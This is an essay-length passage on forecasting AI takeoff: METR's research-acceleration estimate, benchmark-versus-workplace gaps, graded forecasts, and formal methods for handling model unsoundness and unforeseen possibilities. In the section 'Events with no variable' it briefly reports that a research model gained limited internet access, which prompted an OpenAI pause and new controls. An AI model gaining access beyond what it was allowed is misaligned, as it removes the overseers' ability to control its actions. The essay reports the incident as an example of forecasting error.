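Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers anywhere near ten times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, making every researcher seven times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9. With that speedup, Anthropic would be better off losing 91% of its computing power for experiments than losing its AI models, a trade Tadepalli suspects few of its researchers would accept. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that the newest AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast as GPT-5.2 does.

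The OpenAI answers are probably better evidence than the polls at Anthropic, because people had to think about what they would give up. But the answers measure the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so the gain over having no AI must be larger.

### Faster research and superintelligence

Tadepalli argues that even if METR's measurements are all correct, its report gives no evidence about whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Many people who expect slow progress already accept that AI may automate AI research. They expect the delay to come afterwards, for example because data on other kinds of work is hard to collect. Anthropic's acceleration gives them no reason to change their minds about that delay.

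In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research becoming fully automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires better AI to produce enough extra research to improve AI at an increasing rate, even with a fixed supply of chips. Faster progress towards automation is some evidence for this, since the same feedback may have caused the acceleration, but the evidence is weaker if much of it came from chips.

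METR measured how fast ability is growing now, but in the previous section's equation, an explosion depends on the exponent. Even an accurate measure of current speed is compatible with any exponent.

### Minutes at work and hours on tests

Another objection to the November forecasts comes from data on how AI performs inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on research work at OpenAI and Google. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gives 80% reliability on tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. The corresponding central estimates for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

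Matching each company's own models to their test scores reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, which is still a large gap. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October. Tests tend to use tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, and ordinary research has fewer such tasks.

A forecast that treats test results as a guide to real work therefore has a structural error. If the 133-fold gap stayed constant and time horizons doubled every 4.5 months, AI would reach any given task length at work about 32 months later than on tests. The delay would be longer if the gap kept widening.

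The choice of 80% reliability makes the gap look especially large. Suppose 15% of the tasks people give to AI are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. AI would then have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no AI could reach 80%. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Progress at a lower standard of reliability has been fast. In the OpenAI report that supplied Naam's data, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

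Naam's criticism applies most directly to forecasts that extrapolate time horizons. The November revision relied mainly on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Naam had little Anthropic data to compare. But METR's estimate also comes largely from tests with clear answers, so the same gap could affect what a doubling on those tests means for actual research.

### Mathematics thirty years early

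In the longer record of forecasts from 2025 and 2026, more forecasts underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The comparison includes Todd's own forecasts.

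| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
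| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, yet AI passed both at least a year early. Outcomes stayed within the stated ranges for three of Todd's five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Revenue was the only measure on which Todd seemed likely to have been too optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

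Todd gives two reasons for the misses. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Choosing the wrong rate was a parameter error. The second is that Todd had misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had tended to treat it as equal to one from 10% to 12%. This was a structural error, because a straight line can't follow such a curve, whatever its slope.

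Forecasters missed by far more on original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and the matrix multiplication bound followed in November.

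Researchers with a median of 2054 could still have thought 2026 was possible. A forecaster with a median about 30 years away who gave every year the same chance would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which amounts to 3.8 bits of surprise.

Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. The error was structural because it concerned how two abilities relate. Expecting too little connection between them made progress look slower than it turned out to be, whereas expecting test results to carry over to office work assumed too much connection and made progress look faster. Mathematics resembles chess in that a proof is much easier to check than to find, which may be why AI's ability carried over so well.

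### Forecasts that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive prominent forecasts of 2025, and most of its measures have progressed more slowly than it predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%.

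The results behind this average varied widely. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Todd reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for its leading company.

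Progress in time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error. A forecast can therefore miss because the forecaster published the wrong curve, even if they made no mistake about AI.

AI's effect on research also lagged behind the scenario in February, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how useful AI had been at the start of 2025. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers in those nine months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. Both are possible, since nobody measures this effect directly.

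Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, with AI able to complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August, but this did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Companies had greatly increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, but no large jump followed. Greenblatt had considered a jump only plausible, so the forecast missed mildly, and bad luck may partly explain the miss.

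### Events with no variable

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause was an unlisted event because a forecasting model of chips, researchers and ideas has no variable for it, so nobody could have predicted it by choosing better numbers for the model.

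It was hardly an unknown unknown, however, because people had discussed pauses for years. Lifland and colleagues explicitly exclude them by making their forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. A long pause would not prove such a forecast wrong, but the forecast would no longer help people predict what would happen.

An eleven-day pause makes little difference to a takeoff that lasts a year. The rules introduced after a pause may matter more, since OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and reviews each one before its staff can use it. If more capable models cause more incidents, the delays could also grow with capability, and omitting factors that grow this way causes the largest errors in a growth forecast.

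Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this kind of surprise will become more important. Some forecasters earned their reputations by taking steady trends seriously when the future of AI depended mostly on technology. The same methods work badly for politics, the economy and culture, which now have more influence. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly described text predictors turning into chatbots and then into agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed.

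Forecasters in other fields also struggle to predict events. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% named the event that moved markets. This probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, because prices already reflect what most people expect, so the events that move markets are mostly the ones people failed to predict.

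Nardo is probably right that AI forecasters have a better record on technology than on politics, but one successful scenario is a small sample, and the technical record is easy to overstate. More than a thousand AI researchers gave a forecast for mathematics that was nearly three decades too late, and the AI Futures Project mispredicted a technical quantity over three months. The accuracy of a takeoff forecast is limited by both kinds of prediction, and politics matters most if technical progress is fast enough to provoke a reaction.

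### What seems obvious afterwards

Some people said that METR's findings should not have surprised anyone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised mainly by other people's surprise, having already made large updates towards fast progress. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 alongside one of its models. Anyone who read that estimate could have anticipated at least part of METR's findings.

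People tend to remember their past expectations as closer to the truth than they were. Before Richard Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When later asked to recall those estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Mowshowitz may remember his expectations correctly, but this bias is a reason to give more weight to forecasts written down in advance. The AI Futures Project's figure of less than 4% is useful for this reason, even though it makes the group look bad.

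The same problem affects explanations. Tadepalli now writes that it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to give its researchers more computing power than usual after seeing them become much more productive. But in a first analysis of METR's report, earlier the same month, Tadepalli had assumed that computing power for experiments had stayed on trend, and so had Cotra. The missing factor was neither secret nor complicated, but it became obvious only when someone asked what else could have caused the acceleration.

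This makes it hard to separate unknown unknowns from known factors that forecasters neglected. Once someone has named a factor, it is easy to believe that everyone always knew about it. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs to list what the model leaves out before the result is known.

### Which way the misses point

Most of the 2026 misses on technical progress were underestimates, and many had the same cause. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores, programming scores and time horizons were too low largely because forecasters gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024. These misses therefore give less support than they seem to for the view that surprises make AI progress faster than forecast.

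Counting these misses separately can reverse the conclusion. Take again the forecaster who expects progress to have outpaced the forecast in 70% of misses, and the one who expects 50%. If progress was faster than forecast in eight of ten independent misses, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by about 5 to 1. But if all eight had the same cause, they would count as roughly one miss, leaving one fast surprise and two slow ones, and the evidence would favour the second forecaster by about 2 to 1.

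Parameter errors also don't test Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns possibilities that the models leave out. The probable structural errors and unlisted events include surprises in both directions. Mathematics progressed faster than forecasters expected because they had separated two abilities that turned out to be closely linked. Work inside companies progressed more slowly than the tests implied, and OpenAI's pause caused a delay. Three cases are far too few to show whether such surprises tend to speed up or slow down progress, particularly when people still disagree about how to classify the largest recent forecasting error.

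The agents that produced these surprises also differ from the one in Yudkowsky's argument, which searches possibilities its forecasters cannot list and selects the good ones. Most AI progress so far has come from human researchers with increasing help from AI, and they have mostly pursued methods that forecasters already knew about. AI has come closest to Yudkowsky's agent in mathematics, where it has found proofs that experts had missed for decades. But a mathematician or a proof checker can test a proof before anyone relies on it, and many methods for improving AI have no such test.

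The record up to 2026 could have been much the same whether superintelligence would gain a great deal from unknown possibilities or very little. Suppose this record had a 60% chance of occurring if the gain would be large and a 50% chance if it would be small. Someone who began with even odds should then move only to 6 to 5 in favor of a large gain.

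## Giving a probability to what the model leaves out

The record of past misses is too thin to show how far anyone should trust a takeoff model, but forecasters still have to turn its output into a probability that people can act on. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a model gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the model is sound. The full probability also has to cover the case in which it isn't:

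P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a model puts the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year at 10%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound. If the chance of such a takeoff is 30% when the model is unsound, the total probability is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 16%. If that chance is 5%, the total is 8.5%. The forecaster can't get this chance from the model, and depending on its value, the total could be anything from 7% to 37%.

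### What soundness covers

A model is sound in this sense if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the forecast requires, even if it isn't exactly true. Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. In a takeoff forecast, the theory might be that research output depends on labour, computing power and the existing stock of ideas. The model would be a particular set of equations, and the calculations would be the code that runs them. If the forecaster gives the theory a probability of 0.9, the model 0.8 assuming the theory is adequate, and the calculations 0.97, the product is about 0.7.

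The third figure may be too optimistic. Audits that Ord and colleagues cite found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and the original *AI 2027* model contained a bug.

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very unlikely disasters. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

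Their real example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to observe it if they had.

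Ord and colleagues' own paper has a flaw of this kind, because its example of model failure is the lithium-7 explanation of Castle Bravo, which is probably false. But they calculate that their conclusion would hold even for someone with strong doubts about their method. Someone who thought the method had a 90% chance of being wrong should still put the one-in-a-billion risk at about one in ten million.

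When a model gives an event a one in a billion chance, doubt about the model will almost always raise the estimate. But when a model gives a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, doubt can raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether a fast takeoff is more or less than 10% likely if the model is unsound. Ord and colleagues accept this, and describe the probability of the event given a flawed argument as the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

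A second model can make it less likely that every available model is unsound. If two models each have a 30% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 9%. But takeoff models tend to use the same data and similar growth equations, so they can share flaws. If a shared flaw accounts for 20 percentage points of each model's 30%, the chance that both are unsound rises to about 21%.

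### Counting new kinds of surprise

Past surprises might give some idea of what to expect when a model fails. Alan Turing devised a method for a similar problem during his wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations.

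Suppose a forecaster has a list of 20 surprises in AI forecasting, and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then 12/20, or 60%. This is the share of surprises on the list that would have been of a new kind if they had arrived after the other 19.

The estimate depends on how the forecaster sorts the surprises, because causes of forecasting errors lack the fairly clear boundaries that butterfly species have. With fine enough categories, every surprise is in its own category and the estimate is 100%. If the only categories are "faster than expected" and "slower than expected", and each contains several surprises, the estimate is zero.

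The method also assumes that future surprises will come from the same source as past ones. Most surprises on today's list came from human researchers and companies, but AI systems would produce many of the surprises during takeoff. The 60% is only the chance that the next surprise will be new in kind. It doesn't measure how likely a surprise is to occur or whether it would speed up takeoff, so it can't replace the missing number in the soundness formula.

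Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines other rules for predicting novelty. The oldest, from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838, gives a new kind a probability of 1/(T + 1) after T observations. A more flexible rule gives

(α × number of kinds seen so far + θ) ÷ (T + θ).

Here θ reflects how strongly the forecaster expected new kinds of surprise at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind raises the expectation of more. De Morgan's rule is the case where θ is 1 and α is 0. Suppose the 20 surprises were of 15 kinds and θ is 1. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 5% if α is 0, 40% if α is 0.5 and 62% if α is 0.8.

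Schipper treats α and θ as part of a person's own beliefs, which an observer could infer from the bets that person would accept. A forecaster therefore still has to supply the expectations, and the rules only keep them consistent from one surprise to the next.

They also assume that order doesn't matter, so a familiar surprise followed by a new one is as likely as the reverse order. That would be wrong if AI systems found new kinds of method more often as they improved.

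### A line for everything else

A forecaster can also skip the counting and give a probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". The main objection is that this hypothesis may not mean anything definite. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that to understand "all the other ways the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those they cannot describe. De Canson defends the catch-all in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On this view, becoming aware of something new means learning to draw finer distinctions within a set of possibilities that already included it.

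Steele and Stefánsson propose a more modest catch-all that covers only what a person suspects they have left out. They compare it with the vague events people use in everyday decisions. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. Similarly, a forecaster can give 10% to "some unforeseen problem with chip supply" without claiming to grasp every possible future.

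To forecast the length of takeoff, a forecaster needs both a probability for the catch-all and an estimate of how long takeoff would last if something unlisted happened. Many forecasters make this estimate without stating it. Suppose the listed possibilities have a total probability of 90% and an average takeoff of 24 months, but the forecaster publishes an overall average of 30 months. The catch-all must then have an average of 84 months, since 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 84 = 30. A forecaster who finds 84 months absurd should change either the 10% or the 30 months.

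Steele and Stefánsson reason in this way about a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If the policy-maker favours the plan under every outcome they can list but rejects it overall, they must expect the unlisted outcomes to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. They might base this on how bad the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were. A takeoff forecaster can also draw on past cases, but those include both unexpected delays and unexpected progress.

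### When the list grows

Sooner or later, somebody names a possibility that was missing from the list, and the forecaster has to make room for it. When ordinary Bayesian learning rules out a possibility, the others grow in proportion to fill the gap. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the same operation backwards. When a new possibility appears, the old ones shrink in proportion, so for any two old possibilities A and B,

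new P(A) ÷ new P(B) = old P(A) ÷ old P(B).

The forecaster in the earlier example gave 20% to a takeoff of under a year, 50% to one of between one and five years, and 30% to anything longer. If this forecaster now thinks of a permanent government halt and gives it 10%, the other probabilities fall to 18%, 45% and 27%. The rule gives no way to choose the 10%. Karni and Vierø (2016) later added beliefs about the chance of discovering something currently unimaginable.

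The main objection is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests something he hadn't thought of, that they might be planning a surprise party for him. This makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) similarly allows for disclosures that both make someone aware of a possibility and give them information.

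The same thing would happen in takeoff forecasting. A forecaster who hears for the first time about experiments that run at a fixed pace should cut the chance of a takeoff under a year by much more than the chance of one over five years. Even the halt doesn't quite fit the rule, because governments have more time to order one during a slow takeoff, so more of its 10% should probably come from the longer outcomes.

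A defender of reverse Bayesianism can split the change into two steps, first adding the new possibility while keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and then updating on anything learned from it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a general rule of this kind, which reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the second step adds no information. Steele and Stefánsson find the split artificial because no separate event prompts the second step. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction on reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. Pettigrew looked for a replacement in the standard arguments for how to respond to new evidence, but found that arguments supporting the same rule for evidence lead to different rules for new possibilities.

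Proportional scaling is still a reasonable default when the new possibility seems to have no bearing on the old ones. The novelty rules that Schipper examined use it too, so they share its weakness.

### Expecting to be surprised in a known direction

A forecaster may not know what will join the list and still have views about its likely effect on the forecast. As with logical induction, the current estimate must already match the average of the possible later ones. If the forecaster can list those later probabilities, then

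current probability = sum of (chance of holding each later probability × that probability).

The possible rises and falls, weighted by their chances, must therefore sum to zero.

Steele and Stefánsson extend this rule to cases where people expect to become aware of new possibilities, and call it Awareness Reflection. In their example, a person gives 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some kind of weather they haven't thought of. The person expects that, once they learn what the third kind is, they will either give sun 60% and cloud 20%, or the reverse, with equal chances. The average is 40% for each, so the beliefs are consistent. But the person is certain that one will end up three times as likely as the other, and is therefore certain that reverse Bayesianism will fail.

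Breaking the rule can guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff of under a year a 40% chance but is sure that learning more will raise this to 60%. Today they would accept 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if takeoff is that short. Later they would buy it back for 60 cents, losing 20 cents however long takeoff lasts. Steele and Stefánsson describe a set of bets that guarantees a loss even when the forecaster doesn't know which later belief they will hold.

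The rule applies only if the forecaster trusts the later belief. Someone who expects a persuasive AI to talk them into a view doesn't have to adopt that view now. The forecaster must also be able to give probabilities to their own later beliefs, which is a demanding requirement. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), Steele and Stefánsson concede that a related principle, about how much one will value outcomes, may rarely apply.

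Within these limits, a forecaster who thinks that unlisted discoveries and obstacles will speed up or slow down progress on balance should already have included that effect in the forecast. The unlisted factors don't have to cancel out. If the forecaster expects them to save a net three months, the forecast should be three months shorter than the model's output.

Expecting no change on average is compatible with being fairly sure which way the next change will go. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving at the end of each tenth of a year. At the start, the average wait is one year. After the first tenth of a year, there is a 90% chance that nothing has happened, and the expected date moves 0.1 years later. There is a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived, 0.9 years earlier than expected. The expected change is

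0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

This forecaster will report a delay nine times out of ten. There is a 35% chance of ten delays in a row, which would look like bias to anyone counting revisions, even though the forecast was right all along. Frequent small delays can balance rare large accelerations, so a fair test of a forecaster has to consider the size of the changes as well as how many went each way. Counting how many misses were too slow or too fast, as suggested earlier, can test a claim about how often each kind occurs, but not a claim about the average length of takeoff.

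The rule also doesn't apply to medians, which most takeoff forecasters publish. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and will soon learn which is right. The median is 2030, and it will either stay there or jump to 2040. On average it will move from 2030 to 2034, which was the mean date from the start, although nothing is wrong with the forecaster's beliefs.

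### Widening and shifting

Forecasters who worry about what their model omits often say they are "more uncertain", which could mean they have widened the forecast, shifted it or both. Suppose a forecast for the length of takeoff follows a bell curve centred on 36 months, with a standard deviation of 12. One forecaster widens it by raising the standard deviation to 18, while another keeps the standard deviation at 12 and shifts the centre to 30.

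| Forecast | Under 12 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Widened | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Shifted | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Widening the forecast and shifting it towards shorter takeoffs both make a takeoff of under a year much more likely. But widening also makes a very long takeoff more likely, while shifting nearly rules it out. Someone who raises the chance of a fast takeoff only because the model might be wrong should normally raise the chance of a slow one too. Shifting the forecast requires a reason to think that the omitted factors would mostly push it in one direction.

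To apply the soundness formula, the forecaster needs a whole distribution for the case in which the model is unsound, not just the chance of one event. If that distribution has the same average as the model's but a wider spread, doubt about the model widens the forecast without changing its average. If its average is 26 months, compared with 36 for the model's, and the model has a 30% chance of being unsound, the overall average falls to 33 months.

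A surprise that is equally likely to halve or double the length of takeoff raises the average length, so forecasters who think in ratios can shift a forecast just by widening it. Suppose the median is 36 months, and about two-thirds of the probability lies between 22 and 59 months. If the forecaster widens this range to between 13 and 98 months, the median stays at 36, but the average rises from about 41 months to 59. A forecaster who only wanted to express more doubt has added a year and a half to the average. Forecasters should say whether they meant to keep the median or the average fixed.

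### When no number is defensible

All of these methods eventually need a judgement that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how much probability to give the catch-all. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decision-making for altruists, thinks that this problem undermines some decisions completely. The argument concerns impartial altruists, people who want to choose whatever has the best consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets it out in three premises:

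1. To justify preferring one action to another on these grounds, a person needs a reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If a person's understanding of the possible consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason in either direction, and they can't call the actions equal either. The actions are then incomparable.
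3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any action is in fact that coarse, partly because there are so many possibilities they haven't thought of.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replaces a single expected value with a range that allows for possibilities people are unaware of, because there are many plausible ways to fill in the missing details. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value however those details are filled in.

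Suppose a forecaster refuses to choose a number for the case where the model is unsound, so the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year is anywhere from 7% to 37%. A government is considering an emergency plan that would prevent 100 units of harm in such a takeoff and have no effect otherwise.

| Cost of the plan | Expected net benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 32 | Adopt it |
| 20 | −13 to 17 | None |
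| 40 | −33 to −3 | Reject it |

The lack of a defensible number prevents a decision only in the middle case. DiGiovanni would reply that an impartial altruist must count much more than the harm during takeoff, including effects on civilisation over millions of years, and that this makes the ranges so wide that every case is like the middle one. This is plausible for such distant effects, but it is much less of a problem for a government that wants to protect its citizens over the next ten years.

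A common objection is that unknown consequences should cancel out, because people don't know their direction. Ord and colleagues say something similar about dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the effects is different from knowing that they balance. The rule about expected changes of belief doesn't help either, because it applies only to people who already have definite probabilities.

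Another objection is that people have to choose something. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI risk assessment among other cases, argues that rough and disputed probabilities are all anyone has when a choice is unavoidable. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one action over another. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't help people decide.

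In August 2026, an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum invited replies to DiGiovanni and received 76. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who argued that some actions can be ruled out even if no probability is defensible. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is anywhere from 20% to 80%. A plan for a fast takeoff is worth 10 if takeoff is fast and nothing if it is slow, and a plan for a slow takeoff is worth the reverse. A compromise is worth 4 either way. The compromise is better than each plan at some probabilities and worse at others, so DiGiovanni's test does not settle which is better. But tossing a coin to choose between the two plans has an expected value of 5 at every probability, so preferring the coin toss to the compromise is justified.

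This is a good reply to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two plans. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, also doubted that people could identify such cases in practice. An action that is best under one set of probabilities may look terrible under another. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

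Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that DiGiovanni's test is too abrupt. In the government example, a plan that costs 7 passes, but one that costs 8 fails because a single extreme estimate goes against it. Vinding suggested measuring how strongly the estimates favour an action, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, the plan scores 1 if it costs 7, 0.93 if it costs 8 and 0.13 if it costs 20. This seems closer to how a sensible official would treat the three plans. But the score depends on where the ranges end, and Clifton thinks those limits are hopelessly vague for impartial altruists.

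### Policies that do well across models

People who can't defend a probability can still look for policies that work reasonably well whichever model is right. If the compromise in Thornley's example were worth 6 instead of 4, it would beat the coin toss at every probability and never fall more than 4 short of the best plan, while each specialised plan could fall 10 short. Performing equally under every model isn't enough to make a policy a good choice, because the compromise worth 4 does that too and doesn't beat the coin toss.

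Vinding recommends research that improves estimates and resources with many uses. A team of independent AI evaluators, for example, would be useful whether takeoff lasted six months or six years, whereas a ten-year retraining programme would help only in a slow takeoff. The safety margin for Castle Bravo was similarly general, because it covered the bomb's total yield, whatever produced it.

A policy that does well under every listed model may still fail under one that nobody listed. Testing it on a thousand versions of the same equation gives little protection, because all of them would share any structural error. Using models with different structures gives better protection, as does asking people with no stake in the policy to look for cases where it would do harm. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that, in risk assessments, one team estimate the risk and another try to show that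 the danger is real.

DiGiovanni suggests testing which forecasting methods work best when possibilities are missing. Researchers could try the methods first in fields where discoveries that overturn earlier conclusions are rare, and then in fields where such discoveries are common.
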